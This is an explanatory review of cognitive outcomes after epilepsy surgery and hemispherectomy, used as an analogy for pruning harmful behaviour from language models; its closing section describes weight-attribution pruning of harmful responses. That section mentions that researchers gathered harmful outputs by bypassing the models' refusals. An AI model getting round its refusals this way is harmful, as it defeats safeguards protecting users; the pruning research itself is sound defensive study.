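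The most recent pooled figures come from Stavrogianni, Poprelka and colleagues (2025), in *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing traditional surgical approaches and laser interstitial thermal therapy*. They combined 34 studies of adults whose seizures started in the inner part of the temporal lobe. The studies followed patients for at least six months and used reliable change or a similar threshold to identify changes in ability. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

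| Outcome | Open resection | Laser ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal memory worse after left-sided surgery | 36% (28–45%) | 29% (9–62%) |
| Naming worse after left-sided surgery | 43% (27–61%) | 9% (3–22%) |
| Visual memory worse after right-sided surgery | 16% (8–29%) | 19% (3–61%) |
| Naming better after right-sided surgery | 27% (5–71%) | 27% (10–53%) |

Verbal memory suffers much more from surgery on the left. After open surgery on the right, it declined in only 14% of patients. Visual memory declined in 16% of patients after open surgery on either side, although neuropsychologists have traditionally expected it to suffer more from surgery on the right. Since 5–10% of patients whose memory has not changed would appear to decline by chance, a rate of 16% probably means a real loss in about one patient in ten.

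The figures are too uncertain to show whether laser surgery spares memory. They come from 96 patients for verbal memory and only 26 for visual memory.

The laser has a clear advantage for naming, although 43% may overstate the risk of open surgery. One of the nine studies behind that figure tested the naming of famous faces as well as objects, and 21 of its 22 patients declined. When Stavrogianni and colleagues counted only standard removals of the front of the temporal lobe, the rate was 35%, still far above the laser's 9%. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, but the laser patients tended to be older, which should have made naming decline more likely.

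Much of the naming loss after open surgery may come from the cortex around the hippocampus, which the laser largely spares.

Patients can also lose part of their vision, though not because the removed tissue processed it. Fibres that carry visual signals loop forward through the temporal lobe, and a surgeon can cut them while removing other tissue. The front of this loop lies 20 to 50 mm behind the tip of the lobe, according to Vakharia and colleagues, so a cut that spares one patient's fibres can sever another's. They cite a review of almost 1,000 patients at one hospital, in which 9.4% of those with temporal lobe resections were left with a permanent defect bad enough to rule out driving. Many more lose some vision without noticing, as over half of the surgical group did in the Wiebe trial. Surgeons have prevented these defects by displaying a map of the fibres in the eyepiece of the operating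 microscope.

### Does stopping more seizures cost more naming?

Laser surgery stops seizures slightly less often than open surgery, so surgeons may be able to protect naming only by leaving more patients with seizures.

Stavrogianni and colleagues compared 14 studies that reported both seizure freedom and naming decline after left-sided surgery. Naming decline was more common in studies with higher rates of seizure freedom. They estimated about 16% higher odds of naming decline for each additional ten percentage points of seizure freedom, but the result was borderline (*p* = 0.0508). The laser's advantage remained after they adjusted for seizure freedom.

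If patients had to choose between fewer seizures and better naming, that would suggest that the tissue that starts seizures partly overlaps with the tissue that supports naming, or is too close to it for surgeons to separate the two. Better surgical technique could then help only to a limited extent.

But a pattern across studies may not hold across patients. In *Resection of dominant fusiform gyrus is associated with decline of naming function*, Reindl, Allgäuer and colleagues (2022) followed 121 patients in Erlangen, Germany, after left temporal resections. Six months later, 70% of those whose naming had declined were free of disabling seizures, compared with 84% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from a trade-off between naming and seizure control.

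There is better evidence that removing more tissue can harm memory. Vakharia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which removing the front of the temporal lobe had an 8% higher rate of seizure freedom than removing only the amygdala and hippocampus through a small opening. Patients tend to have better memory after the more selective operation.

The harm from removing more tissue seems to depend on where that tissue lies. Sone, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Surgical Extent for Memory and Seizure Outcome in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, measured how far back one London surgeon had removed the left hippocampus in 74 patients. Verbal memory declined in 2 of the 20 patients who lost up to 55% of its length (10%) and in 22 of the 54 who lost more (41%). Half of the first group and 44% of the second still had seizures. The amount removed from the piriform cortex, a small area involved in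 smell, did predict seizure freedom. A surgeon might therefore protect memory and stop seizures in more patients by removing less of the hippocampus and more of the piriform cortex.

The researchers chose the 55% limit after seeing the same patients' results, which probably exaggerates its benefit. With only 20 patients in the smaller group, they also could not rule out moderately worse seizure control.

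In one study that Vakharia and colleagues cite, 8% of patients had seizures that stayed the same or got worse after surgery, and their cognition also declined.

### Functional adequacy and functional reserve

*Reorganization of Verbal and Nonverbal Memory in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* presents two rival models of what may determine how much memory a patient loses after surgery. The first is *functional adequacy*, which is how well the tissue that surgeons plan to remove still works. On this model, a patient with a healthy left hippocampus could lose a lot of memory when surgeons remove it. On the second model, *functional reserve*, the loss depends on whether the right hippocampus can support memory alone.

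For a long time, most of the evidence favoured the adequacy account, in which memory loss depends on how well the removed hippocampus was working. In *Preoperative fMRI predicts memory decline following anterior temporal lobe resection*, patients memorized words in a scanner before surgery. Among those who had surgery on the language-dominant side, patients with more activity in the hippocampus that surgeons later removed lost more verbal memory. Activity in the opposite hippocampus did not predict the loss. *Functional and Structural Correlates of Memory* reports that patients with a scarred hippocampus also tend to lose less, presumably because the scarred tissue was doing less. Sone and colleagues, however, found no clear difference.

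The adequacy of the tissue to be removed explains why patients with good memory before surgery tend to lose more of it. Their scores are good partly because that tissue still works.

*Cross-material memory prediction* (Reisch, Hagemann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reserve also matters. This retrospective study covered 105 patients in Bielefeld, Germany, who had the same operation on the left temporal lobe. All had scarring in the inner temporal lobe and language in the left hemisphere. Six months after surgery, they recalled an average of 1.6 fewer words from a list of 15 than before it. By the test's criterion for reliable change, a difference of at least three words, 33% had declined, 59% were stable and 8% had improved.

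Among patients with equal visual memory before surgery, those whose verbal memory had been one standard deviation better lost 0.9 more words. Among those with equal verbal memory, patients whose visual memory had been one standard deviation better lost 0.7 fewer words. Reisch and colleagues interpret the first result as adequacy and the second as reserve. Good visual memory may indicate that the remaining tissue works well enough to help with words.

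Part of the first result could be a statistical artefact, because someone who scores unusually high one day will probably score lower next time even without surgery, and someone who recalls hardly any words has few left to lose. The second result is harder to explain this way. Patients with normal visual memory lost 1.0 word on average and those with poor visual memory lost 2.2, and there is no obvious reason for chance errors on a word test to differ between groups defined by a different test.

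These findings are more informative about groups than about individuals. Using both scores, the statistical model of Reisch and colleagues flagged 32 of the 35 patients who declined, but also 39 of the 70 who did not, so more than half of the patients it flagged did not decline. Predictions can be this rough even within surgery, for one standard operation, which matters for any attempt to predict the side effects of pruning from surgical experience.

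Other evidence for reserve is mixed. *Long-term memory trajectories in seizure-free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis* compared 17 patients whose verbal memory had declined long after left-sided surgery with 17 whose memory had not. Four of the patients who declined had scored poorly on a visual memory test before the operation, compared with seven of those who did not. Under the reserve model, poor scores should have been more common among the patients who declined, but the groups are too small to settle the question.

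Some of the reserve may lie in the operated hippocampus, since surgeons usually leave its tail in place. In *Hippocampal Shape Is Associated with Memory Deficits in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, verbal memory declined in 44% of patients whose left hippocampal tail had shrunk before surgery, compared with 19% of the others. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for scarring. Still, it fits Sone and colleagues' finding that patients keep more verbal memory when the surgeon leaves more of the back of the hippocampus.

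Vakharia and colleagues list both very good and very bad scores as warning signs. A normal score suggests that the tissue to be removed still works, while a very low score may mean that the rest of the brain has no spare capacity.

### Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison's amnesia shows that an ability can be lost permanently when it has no reserve. In an ordinary temporal lobe resection, the patient keeps the hippocampus on the other side. Scoville operated on both sides, so Molaison had no intact hippocampus to take over. He was 27 when he had the operation in 1953, and his memory never recovered in the 55 years he lived afterwards.

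Molaison could still learn some skills. Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he did not remember having done the task before. Most of his brain remained, including the parts that learned this skill, but even after many years none of it could take over the memory of events.

Some of his hippocampus had also survived, towards the back on both sides. But Scoville had removed most of the neighbouring cortex that supplies the hippocampus with information, and remaining tissue is of little use as a reserve without the signals it needs.

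### Naming and the age when seizures began

Naming depends partly on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe. Reindl and colleagues located the critical part by comparing what surgeons had removed from different patients. They outlined each surgical cavity on a scan, fitted the scans to a standard brain, and divided that brain into cubes 1 mm across. For each cube removed in at least five patients, they tested whether its loss was associated with a decline in naming.

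Of 121 patients with left temporal resections, 40 named over 10% fewer pictures after surgery than before, but no area stood out as responsible. When the researchers excluded 13 patients whose epilepsy had begun before the age of five, two critical areas appeared, one in the fusiform gyrus and one in the ridge next to it. Naming fell by an average of about 16% after resections that included the fusiform area, compared with 12% for the other area. The fusiform area lies 40 to 46 mm behind the tip of the temporal lobe, close to the back edge of a standard resection, so a few millimetres could determine whether it is removed.

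The odds of a naming decline also rose by 5% for each year later the epilepsy began. A patient whose epilepsy began 20 years later than another's would therefore have odds about 2.7 times as high.

In *Age of epilepsy onset as modulating factor for naming deficit*, Reindl, Walther and colleagues (2023) repeated the mapping in 141 patients with left-sided operations, some of whom had been in the first study. They started with patients whose seizures had begun at age five or later, and the critical area grew as they raised the minimum age of onset step by step. It included part of the hippocampus from a minimum age of ten and was largest at 17, at about 8 cubic centimetres.

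Reindl and colleagues suggest that early seizures cause language to move away from the diseased tissue while the brain is still flexible, either elsewhere in the same hemisphere or to the opposite one. The brain would then have compensated while the diseased tissue was still in place, so naming would no longer depend on that tissue when surgeons remove it years later. The evidence for early childhood is thin, however. Only 13 patients in the first study had such an early onset, and two of them still lost some naming ability.

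The second study also found that patients without a visible lesion had about 3.5 times the odds of a naming decline, with a wide interval from 1.1 to 10.9. This fits the adequacy model, since tissue that looks normal is more likely to work normally. The finding is discouraging for pruning because a harmful subnetwork has no visible lesion either, and these higher-risk patients may be the closest surgical comparison.

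### Abilities that improve after surgery

Patients' abilities can also improve after surgery. Giampiccolo, Binding and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of anterior callosal disconnection on picture naming*, tested 51 patients before frontal lobe surgery and a year afterwards. The patients named an average of 17 out of 30 pictures before surgery and 18 after. A change had to reach four pictures to count as reliable, and by that standard five patients improved and none declined. Eight of the 18 patients who were impaired before surgery scored in the normal range afterwards.

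An average gain of one picture is small, and the study had no comparison group without surgery. The researchers did not correct the average for practice, because earlier work had found little practice effect on this test. They selected the 51 patients from 125 based on which scans and test results were available. In an earlier series of frontal operations that they cite, up to 14% of patients improved at naming and 7% declined. Frontal lobe surgery therefore seems much safer for naming than left temporal lobe surgery, but it still carries some risk.

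Removing a small malformation also does little harm on average. *Cognition in adults with bottom-of-sulcus dysplasia and the consequences of focal resection* (Zheng, Weintrob and colleagues, 2026) reports on adults with malformed cortex at the bottom of one of the brain's folds. Surgeons in Melbourne aimed to remove only the malformed tissue. Thirty-one patients took cognitive tests before surgery and again typically about three months after it. As a group, they did not decline on any of the tests, and they became faster at processing information.

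Four patients did fall by more than 1.5 standard deviations on at least one test. One of them already had very poor naming, which became worse after a resection that also took nearby white matter, the fibres that connect parts of the brain. The overall result is what the adequacy model predicts, because malformed tissue of this kind probably has little useful function. The gain in speed is less certain, because Zheng and colleagues did not correct the scores for practice.

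The longest record of improvement comes from children. Eriksson, Prentice and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term neuropsychological trajectories in children with epilepsy*, examined the test results of 500 children who had surgery at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Before surgery, their IQ fell by about 1.9 points a year relative to other children their age. A child's IQ can fall this way without any loss of skills if the child is learning more slowly than others.

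The first tests after surgery showed no change on average. Depending on the ability, 8–23% of the children had gained at least ten points and 14–28% had lost at least ten. Ten points is a reasonable threshold but sometimes a lenient one. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, and one of the main tests has a reliability between 0.86 and 0.93, so a change must be at least 9 to 13 points to count as reliable at the 90% level, before any correction for practice.

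The benefit appeared only after the first post-surgery test. Children who had become seizure-free improved in IQ, verbal ability, working memory and reading, while those with continuing seizures levelled off or kept declining. The two groups' IQ trends differed by 0.9 points a year.

Seizure freedom may not be the only cause. The children who became seizure-free had scored higher from the start, although both groups had been declining at similar rates before surgery. Many of the seizure-free children also stopped taking medication that can slow thinking. Among them, those off medication after a year scored 8 to 13 points higher in working memory, processing speed and numeracy than those still taking it or tapering off.

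### Why removing tissue might help

The main explanation for these gains is that the diseased tissue had been disrupting healthy tissue elsewhere. Between seizures, an epileptic area can produce brief abnormal discharges that travel along the brain's connections. Giampiccolo and colleagues cite evidence that a region can't respond normally while such a discharge passes through it. Healthy regions may also change their own firing in ways that hold the discharges back but interfere with their usual work. Removing or disconnecting the source would end the disruption, and the researchers compare this to releasing a brake. The idea is old, and Zheng and colleagues use an older term for the source, "nociferous cortex".

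If this is right, patients should improve at tasks that depend on tissue the surgeon left alone. Naming improves in about a quarter of patients after right temporal surgery, which leaves the main language areas intact, though the estimate is very uncertain. Vakharia and colleagues describe a similar pattern in children, with verbal memory improving after surgery on the right temporal lobe and visual memory after surgery on the left.

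Gains should also occur in patients whose medication is not reduced. In the Melbourne study, 82% of patients were taking at least as many drugs as before, so reduced medication is unlikely to explain their faster processing.

It is less clear whether the gains depend on stopping the seizures. In the frontal lobe study, patients who no longer had seizures that impaired awareness were better at naming after surgery than the rest, but their improvement of 0.48 standard deviations was not much more than the whole group's 0.4. Among 21 patients with suitable scans, those who had lost more of certain fibres between the two frontal lobes improved more. Cutting these fibres might help by keeping discharges from spreading, even when some seizures continue. However, *Long-term memory trajectories in seizure-free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis* found that in adults with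 a scarred hippocampus, memory tends to worsen over the long term even if surgery has stopped their seizures.

A patient's score can stay the same after surgery either because the removed tissue did nothing useful or because a gain elsewhere offset its loss. Pruning could produce the same ambiguity, but only if the harmful subnetwork had been interfering with the model's other work. Otherwise, there would be no gain to offset what the model loses.

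## What does removing half of the brain show about compensation?

Hemispherectomy leaves a patient with one working hemisphere, so the remaining brain has to compensate for more than it does after any other epilepsy operation. Most children who have it can later walk and speak. Few can grasp anything with the hand opposite the disconnected hemisphere, and the lost half of their visual field does not return.

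### Who has the operation

Surgeons consider a hemispherectomy when drugs have failed, one badly damaged hemisphere causes most or all of the seizures, and the other hemisphere appears healthy. Schijns, Delev and colleagues (2024), in *Functional hemispheric disconnection procedures for chronic epilepsy*, describe the main causes:

- a stroke around the time of birth, which can destroy much of one hemisphere
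- hemimegalencephaly, in which all or part of one hemisphere grows abnormally large
- Sturge–Weber syndrome, in which abnormal blood vessels spread over the surface of the brain
- Rasmussen encephalitis, a rare inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere

The chance of stopping the seizures depends on their cause. It can exceed 90% when the cause is a stroke, and is about 80% for Sturge–Weber syndrome and at least 60% for hemimegalencephaly.

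Many candidates for the operation already have a weak side, a missing half of the visual field and some cognitive impairment. Vakharia and colleagues note that surgeons generally restrict it to people who have lost meaningful use of the opposite hand. The decision is harder in Rasmussen encephalitis, because a child in the early stages may have only mild weakness, which surgery will make much worse. But waiting is also risky, because continuing seizures can harm the healthy hemisphere. Schijns and colleagues suggest that early surgery may preserve that hemisphere's ability to take over.

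The Montreal neurosurgeon Theodore Rasmussen, who first described the encephalitis, found that he could leave the front and back ends of the hemisphere in place if he cut their connections to the rest of the brain. This stopped seizures as effectively as removing the whole hemisphere and avoided some serious late complications. Diseased tissue can therefore stay in place as long as its signals cannot reach the rest of the brain. The equivalent in the toy network would be to set only the outgoing weight of unit *u* to zero.

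### Walking, speech and reading

The largest study of everyday abilities, *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2023), covers 455 children who had surgery at five centres between 2000 and 2016 and were followed for an average of five years. *Long-term functional outcomes and their predictors after hemispherectomy in 115 children* (Moosa, Jehi and colleagues, 2013) is based on questionnaires sent to families an average of about six years after their children had surgery in Cleveland.

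| Outcome | Ramantani and colleagues | Moosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure-free | 75% | 56% |
| Walks without help | 77% | 83% |
| Speaks | 68% | 70% (satisfactory speech) |
| Reads satisfactorily | not reported | 42% of those older than six |
| Grasps with the affected hand | 8% | not reported |

The Cleveland seizure figure covers all 125 families who answered. The other Cleveland figures leave out ten children who had developed non-epileptic spells.

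Patients who could walk and speak usually did not live independently. Of the 81 Cleveland children of school age, five attended a mainstream school without assistance and 48 with assistance. The others went to special schools or stayed at home. Five of the 24 adults had paid work. More than a quarter of the whole group had serious behavioural problems.

These figures do not show how much harm the operation did, because most of the children already had serious disabilities. *Motor Recovery After a Hemispherectomy* (Bergeron, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2026) gives the Cleveland results for weakness before and after surgery. All but one of the children had a motor deficit beforehand. Weakness on one side of the body stayed the same in 54%, got worse in 36% and improved in 10%.

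Similarly, only 24% of the families reported new visual problems, although the operation removes half of the visual field. Many of the children had probably lost that half before surgery. Others may not have noticed the gap, because patients learn to turn their eyes or head towards what they want to see.

### When seizures return

Disconnecting an entire hemisphere does not always stop the seizures. *Hemispherectomy Outcome Prediction Scale* pooled operations from 32 centres in 12 countries and found that 817 of 1,237 (66%) left the child free of seizures. Because even this operation fails in about a third of children, a surgeon can't guarantee success by removing more of the brain.

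Some operations probably fail because the disease also affects the other hemisphere. In a study of 170 children that NEJM Clinician summarizes, seizures were more likely to return if a scan before surgery had shown abnormal metabolism on both sides of the brain, or if the child had a seizure in the first week after the operation.

In the Cleveland series, children whose seizures returned did worse at walking, speaking and reading and had more behavioural problems. Damage to the remaining hemisphere could cause both the seizures and the disability, but relapse still predicted poor outcomes after Moosa and colleagues adjusted for abnormalities visible there on MRI. Compensation may therefore depend partly on whether the operation stops the seizures.

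Most relapses may come early. In *Hemispherectomy in adults and adolescents*, McGovern, Moosa and colleagues (2019) estimated that 84% of 47 older patients were completely seizure-free at six months and 76% at two years. The rate then held steady for up to 12 years, though half of the patients were followed for less than three years.

Doctors still find it hard to predict relapse in an individual patient. The 32-centre study produced a score for this purpose, and *MRI and pathology comparisons in Rasmussen's encephalitis* tested it on patients with that disease. Children with a score of 1 had a predicted 96% chance of seizure freedom, but only 71% became seizure-free. For children with a score of 2, the predicted chance was 92%, but only 45% became seizure-free. The score ranked the two groups correctly but greatly overestimated how often surgery would stop their seizures.

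### Recognizing words and faces with one hemisphere

In most adults, recognizing written words depends more on the left hemisphere, and recognizing faces depends more on the right. An adult can lose the ability to read after damage to the relevant part of the left hemisphere, or the ability to recognize faces after damage on the right. If these roles were fixed from birth, children who lost the left hemisphere should struggle with words and those who lost the right should struggle with faces.

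Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and their colleagues tested this in 40 people who had had a hemispherectomy in childhood. According to Medical Xpress' *Adults who, as children, had half their brain removed* (2022), participants saw a face for 750 milliseconds and, after a 150-millisecond pause, a second face for 150 milliseconds. They then had to decide whether the two faces were the same. The researchers repeated the test with four-letter words.

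Patients answered correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 96% for people with two hemispheres. Patients with only a left hemisphere did about as well as those with only a right one on both words and faces.

In a second experiment, the researchers made the test fairer by showing the words and faces to one side of the visual field, so that the image first reached only one hemisphere in the comparison group too. The patients still did worse overall, but Medical Xpress, reporting on an early version of the paper, said they matched the comparison group for words shown on the left and faces shown on the right. In both cases, the image first reaches the hemisphere that usually does less to recognize that kind of image.

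The results are good evidence that either hemisphere can learn both tasks, but weaker evidence that one hemisphere is enough. In Pitt Med's *Overheard*, the researchers call it shocking that people with 50% of their brain still perform at roughly 80% accuracy. But the two percentages aren't comparable, because someone who guessed would be right about half the time. Patients made errors on 14% of trials, about three and a half times the comparison group's 4%. The National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022) is more careful in its text than in its headline, since it says the accuracy reveals both the brain's capacity to rewire itself and the limits of that capacity.

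### Language after left-sided surgery

Rasmussen encephalitis provides some of the best evidence that an ability can move to the other hemisphere after a child has acquired it. The disease often begins after a child has learned to talk, and if it affects the hemisphere that supports language, the child gradually loses speech.

*Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) discusses six children whom doctors in Paris followed after disconnecting the language-dominant left hemisphere. The children were four to eight years old at surgery and had had epilepsy for an average of just over a year. Four already had aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. All six regained speech, and their verbal comprehension scores became normal over 3 to 8.3 years.

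The children remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words, producing sentences, listing words by category and working with the sounds that make up words. Someone who tested only their comprehension would have thought they had recovered completely.

Six children are too few to show how often such a recovery happens. The study also had no comparison group, though given the usual course of the disease, the children probably would not have regained language without surgery. Recovery took years, so a test one year after the operation would have missed much of it. Varadkar and Tisdall consider rehabilitation essential during those years.

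### How one hemisphere takes over

The two hemispheres are roughly mirror images, so each area a child loses usually has a counterpart on the other side. The simplest explanation for recovery is that this counterpart takes over. Children who lose the part of the left hemisphere that normally recognizes written words can still learn to read, and brain scans show a matching area on the right responding to words.

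In *Differential functional reorganization of ventral and dorsal visual pathways following childhood hemispherectomy*, Ayzenberg, Granovetter and colleagues (2023) looked for such takeovers in eight patients, four with only a left hemisphere and four with only a right. The patients viewed words, faces, tools and shapes in a scanner. Normally, the left hemisphere responds more strongly to words and tools, and the right responds more strongly to faces and overall shape. More patients showed signs of takeover for words and faces than for tools and shapes.

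The same patients took all the tests, so differences in disease or age at surgery can't easily explain this result. Ayzenberg and colleagues suggest that the areas that respond to tools and shapes mature earlier, which leaves less time for their functions to move. Yet the patients had no obvious trouble with tools or shapes in daily life. Brain scans evidently don't always match behaviour, perhaps because both hemispheres contribute to these tasks from the start.

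A hemisphere that takes over functions from the other must still perform its own, which may suffer as a result. Neuropsychologists use the term "crowding" when the right hemisphere supports language at the expense of the spatial and other nonverbal abilities it would normally handle. In *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025) examined 22 people after a hemispherotomy and classified patients as showing crowding if their verbal IQ was at least ten points higher than their nonverbal IQ.

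Typical scores in the crowding group were 85.5 for verbal IQ and 64.5 for nonverbal IQ, compared with 71.5 and 73.5 in the other patients. The population average is 100, so both groups had losses, but the crowding group seemed to have kept more language and lost more of their other abilities. Among patients who had left-sided surgery, those with crowding also had water moving in a more uniform direction along the right arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres whose counterpart on the left is important for language. This can mean that the fibres are better organized. The researchers scanned the patients only after surgery, so nobody knows when the difference arose.

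The extra work may also affect the grey matter, which contains the bodies of the nerve cells. *Morphometrics of the preserved post-surgical hemisphere in pediatric drug-resistant epilepsy* (Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 young patients with 51 healthy people. The 13 patients with an intact right hemisphere had less grey matter there than the healthy group, but the 19 with an intact left hemisphere showed no such reduction on the left. Granovetter and colleagues suggest that the transfer of language to the right hemisphere may explain this. But only about a quarter of the patients had had a hemispheric operation, and most had no scan from before surgery for comparison.

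Connections between regions may change too. In *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection*, Maallo, Granovetter and colleagues (2020) measured how activity in different parts of the intact hemisphere rose and fell together in nine children, two of whom had lost a hemisphere. They found the usual networks but stronger negative correlations, in which one area's activity rises as another's falls. This might help a smaller amount of cortex keep its functions separate, or it might equally be a sign of competition between them. Nine such different patients are too few to show which explanation is right.

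Brain networks for social understanding can also look normal. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere*, showed a short animated film to four adults who had had surgery between the ages of three months and 20 years. In all four, one network responded to the characters' thoughts and another to their pain, much as in healthy people. All had finished high school, and the three who had lost the right hemisphere had an average IQ of 94. But they described social difficulties, such as having few friends or struggling to read nonverbal signals.

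### Why walking returns and grasping does not

Movement is the clearest example of what compensation requires. The remaining hemisphere must learn to control the weak side of the body, and it needs a pathway to carry its signals there.

The main pathway is the corticospinal tract, which runs from the cortex to the spinal cord. Bergeron and colleagues describe how it develops. At birth, its fibres have immature branches at almost every level of the spinal cord. In the first eight months or so, the branches to the opposite side of the body form direct connections with the cells that drive the muscles, and many of the other branches disappear. Eventually, 80–95% of the fibres cross to the opposite side, so each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand.

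If one hemisphere is damaged early enough, more of the healthy hemisphere's branches to its own side of the body survive, so it can control both hands. Children whose damage occurred in the first two-thirds of pregnancy can recover useful hand function, but those whose damage occurred in late pregnancy or after birth generally can't grasp or make fine finger movements.

Bergeron and colleagues cite a study of 102 patients that fits this account. Before surgery, 50 of them could grasp to some extent with the weak hand. Thirty of those 50 lost the ability, and five of the other 52 gained it. All 25 who could grasp after surgery had brain damage from before or around birth. Ramantani and colleagues likewise found that none of the 61 children with Rasmussen encephalitis could grasp voluntarily with the affected hand.

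Walking is easier to recover because its signals can take another route. Nerve cells in the brainstem receive signals from both hemispheres and send signals down both sides of the spinal cord. They help control posture and repetitive movements of several joints at once, but they do not provide fine control of the fingers. In a 1968 experiment, researchers cut the corticospinal tract on both sides in animals. The animals were limp at first. They gradually recovered the ability to walk and climb, but never their fine hand movements. When the researchers then cut some of the brainstem routes, the animals' larger movements became severely impaired again.

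Even the movements that return may differ from normal ones. Many patients swing the weak leg outwards and walk slowly. Some have mirror movements, in which the weak hand moves involuntarily when they use the good one. Bergeron and colleagues suggest that the cells controlling the two hands are neighbours in the remaining hemisphere, so trying to move one hand sometimes moves both.

Vision has no comparable second route. Each hemisphere's visual cortex receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, and after surgery, signals from the lost half of the field cannot reach the cortex that still works. Spare capacity there is useless because it lacks the necessary input, as Henry Molaison's surviving hippocampal tissue did. Patients compensate by moving their eyes and head, a change in behaviour that does not restore the lost vision.

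### Is half a brain enough?

Patients lose the use of one hemisphere's cortex, but they keep the brainstem, the cerebellum, and often some of the deep structures on the operated side. The popular claim that people can live normally with half a brain therefore exaggerates what these patients lose.

The best-known experiments also involve people who had done well. All eight patients in the study by Ayzenberg and colleagues were seizure-free and could read and write, whereas only 42% of the Cleveland children older than six read satisfactorily. Bisten and colleagues excluded nine of their original 34 patients because those patients couldn't complete the scans. Such studies can show what one hemisphere can do, but not what a typical patient should expect.

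Surgeons rarely remove a hemisphere that works well. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after the operation. *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* found no significant change in walking, grasping or speech in 16 patients, though a series that small could easily have missed a moderate change. These patients lost little function, but this doesn't show that the remaining hemisphere suddenly took over half of the brain's work, because the diseased hemisphere may have been doing very little of it.

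Much of the takeover also happens before surgery. In many patients, scans show that the healthy hemisphere already has an unusually large area controlling movements on its own side of the body. In Rasmussen encephalitis, repeat scans may show language shifting to the other hemisphere as the disease advances, which gives surgeons more confidence that speech will recover. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* points out that the failing hemisphere can mask such changes. Once surgeons remove or disconnect it, abilities that had already moved become apparent, making recovery look faster than it was.

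MRI can help check this in the motor fibres. If they stopped working long ago, the bundle that carries them through the brainstem shrinks. Patients with a shrunken bundle are less likely to become weaker after surgery. McGovern and colleagues found that movement tended to get worse in patients who could walk unaided before surgery and whose bundle had not shrunk. The adequacy model from focal surgery also applies at this larger scale, since patients lose more when the removed tissue still works.

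Compensation also depends on the condition of the remaining hemisphere. In the five-centre study, 55% of the children with abnormalities in that hemisphere could walk unaided, compared with 77% of all the children, and 43% could speak, compared with 68%. Moosa and colleagues found that abnormalities in several lobes of the remaining hemisphere raised the odds of poor language about 14-fold.

Hemispherectomy is good evidence that a brain can move important functions elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that it can do so after suddenly losing healthy tissue. Pruning a model that has been working normally is closer to sudden loss. A harmful subnetwork's useful functions have not had years of gradual decline in which to move elsewhere, so any compensation would have to come from the model's existing capacity or from further training.

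### Age at injury and age at surgery

People often attribute these children's recovery to their age. The idea that younger brains recover better from damage is called the Kennard principle, and animal experiments support it. Rats recover best if they lose the cortex of one hemisphere about a week after birth. In these rats, weak stimulation of the remaining motor cortex can move the forelimb on the same side, which does not happen in rats operated on after 30 days.

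The evidence on language in children is less clear. *Surgical Treatment of Pediatric Epileptic Encephalopathies* describes a review of 43 children in which the cause of the epilepsy predicted language best. Age mattered only in children with acquired damage to the right hemisphere, among whom the older ones did better. Ramantani and colleagues also found that children were more likely to speak if they were older at surgery and less likely to if they had had epilepsy for longer.

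These two findings are compatible. A child who falls ill at six and has surgery at seven is relatively old but has had only a year of seizures, and learned to talk before they began. A child who has surgery in infancy may have had a severe malformation since before birth and never had a period of normal development. Surgeons also tend to operate earliest on the children with the worst epilepsy. Children who have early surgery therefore tend to differ from those who have it later in disease as well as age, so a poor result after early surgery does not show that waiting would have helped.

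The 47 patients in McGovern and colleagues' study were all older than 16 at surgery, and they did about as well as children. About 77% were free of disabling seizures at their last follow-up. Walking and hand function did not change except in patients with intact motor fibres, and 17 of the 19 patients who completed cognitive testing were stable or improved. These results conflict with Medical Xpress's statement that losing a hemisphere in adulthood leads to severe symptoms or death.

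But 41 of the 47 had the original brain injury before age ten, so their brains had years, often decades, to reorganize around the damaged hemisphere before a surgeon disconnected it. The series shows that the operation can be safe in adulthood when the injury dates from childhood. McGovern and colleagues still expect earlier surgery to give better movement, according to NeurologyLive's *Hemispherectomy similarly safe and effective in adults and children with epilepsy*. Only six of their patients were injured at ten or later, too few to show how well an adult brain could compensate for losing a hemisphere that had developed normally.

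## Can a harmful behaviour be found in a network's weights and cut out?

Researchers have come close to finding and removing harmful behaviour in small language models. Orgad and colleagues made three models much less able to produce harmful responses by setting at most about one in 100,000 of their weights to zero, and the models kept most of their other abilities. The same method failed on some other abilities and worked poorly on a model without safety training. How cleanly a behaviour can be removed seems to depend on how many weights it shares with the model's other behaviours.

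### Choosing the weights

To find the weights behind a behaviour, the researchers first collected examples of it by bypassing each model's refusals and recording its responses to 412 harmful requests. For each response they computed the loss, *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives that response to the request, so less likely responses have a higher loss.

They then gave every weight *w* a score:

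score = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*, so the loss changes by about −*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is the score with its sign reversed. For example, if a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5, its score is −0.1, so zeroing it would raise the loss by about 0.1. The harmful response would become about 10% less likely, since *e*<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.90.

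A weight with a negative score supports harmful responses and one with a positive score suppresses them, so a method that ignored the sign would prune both. Orgad and colleagues averaged each weight's score over all the examples and considered pruning only the weights with the most negative averages.

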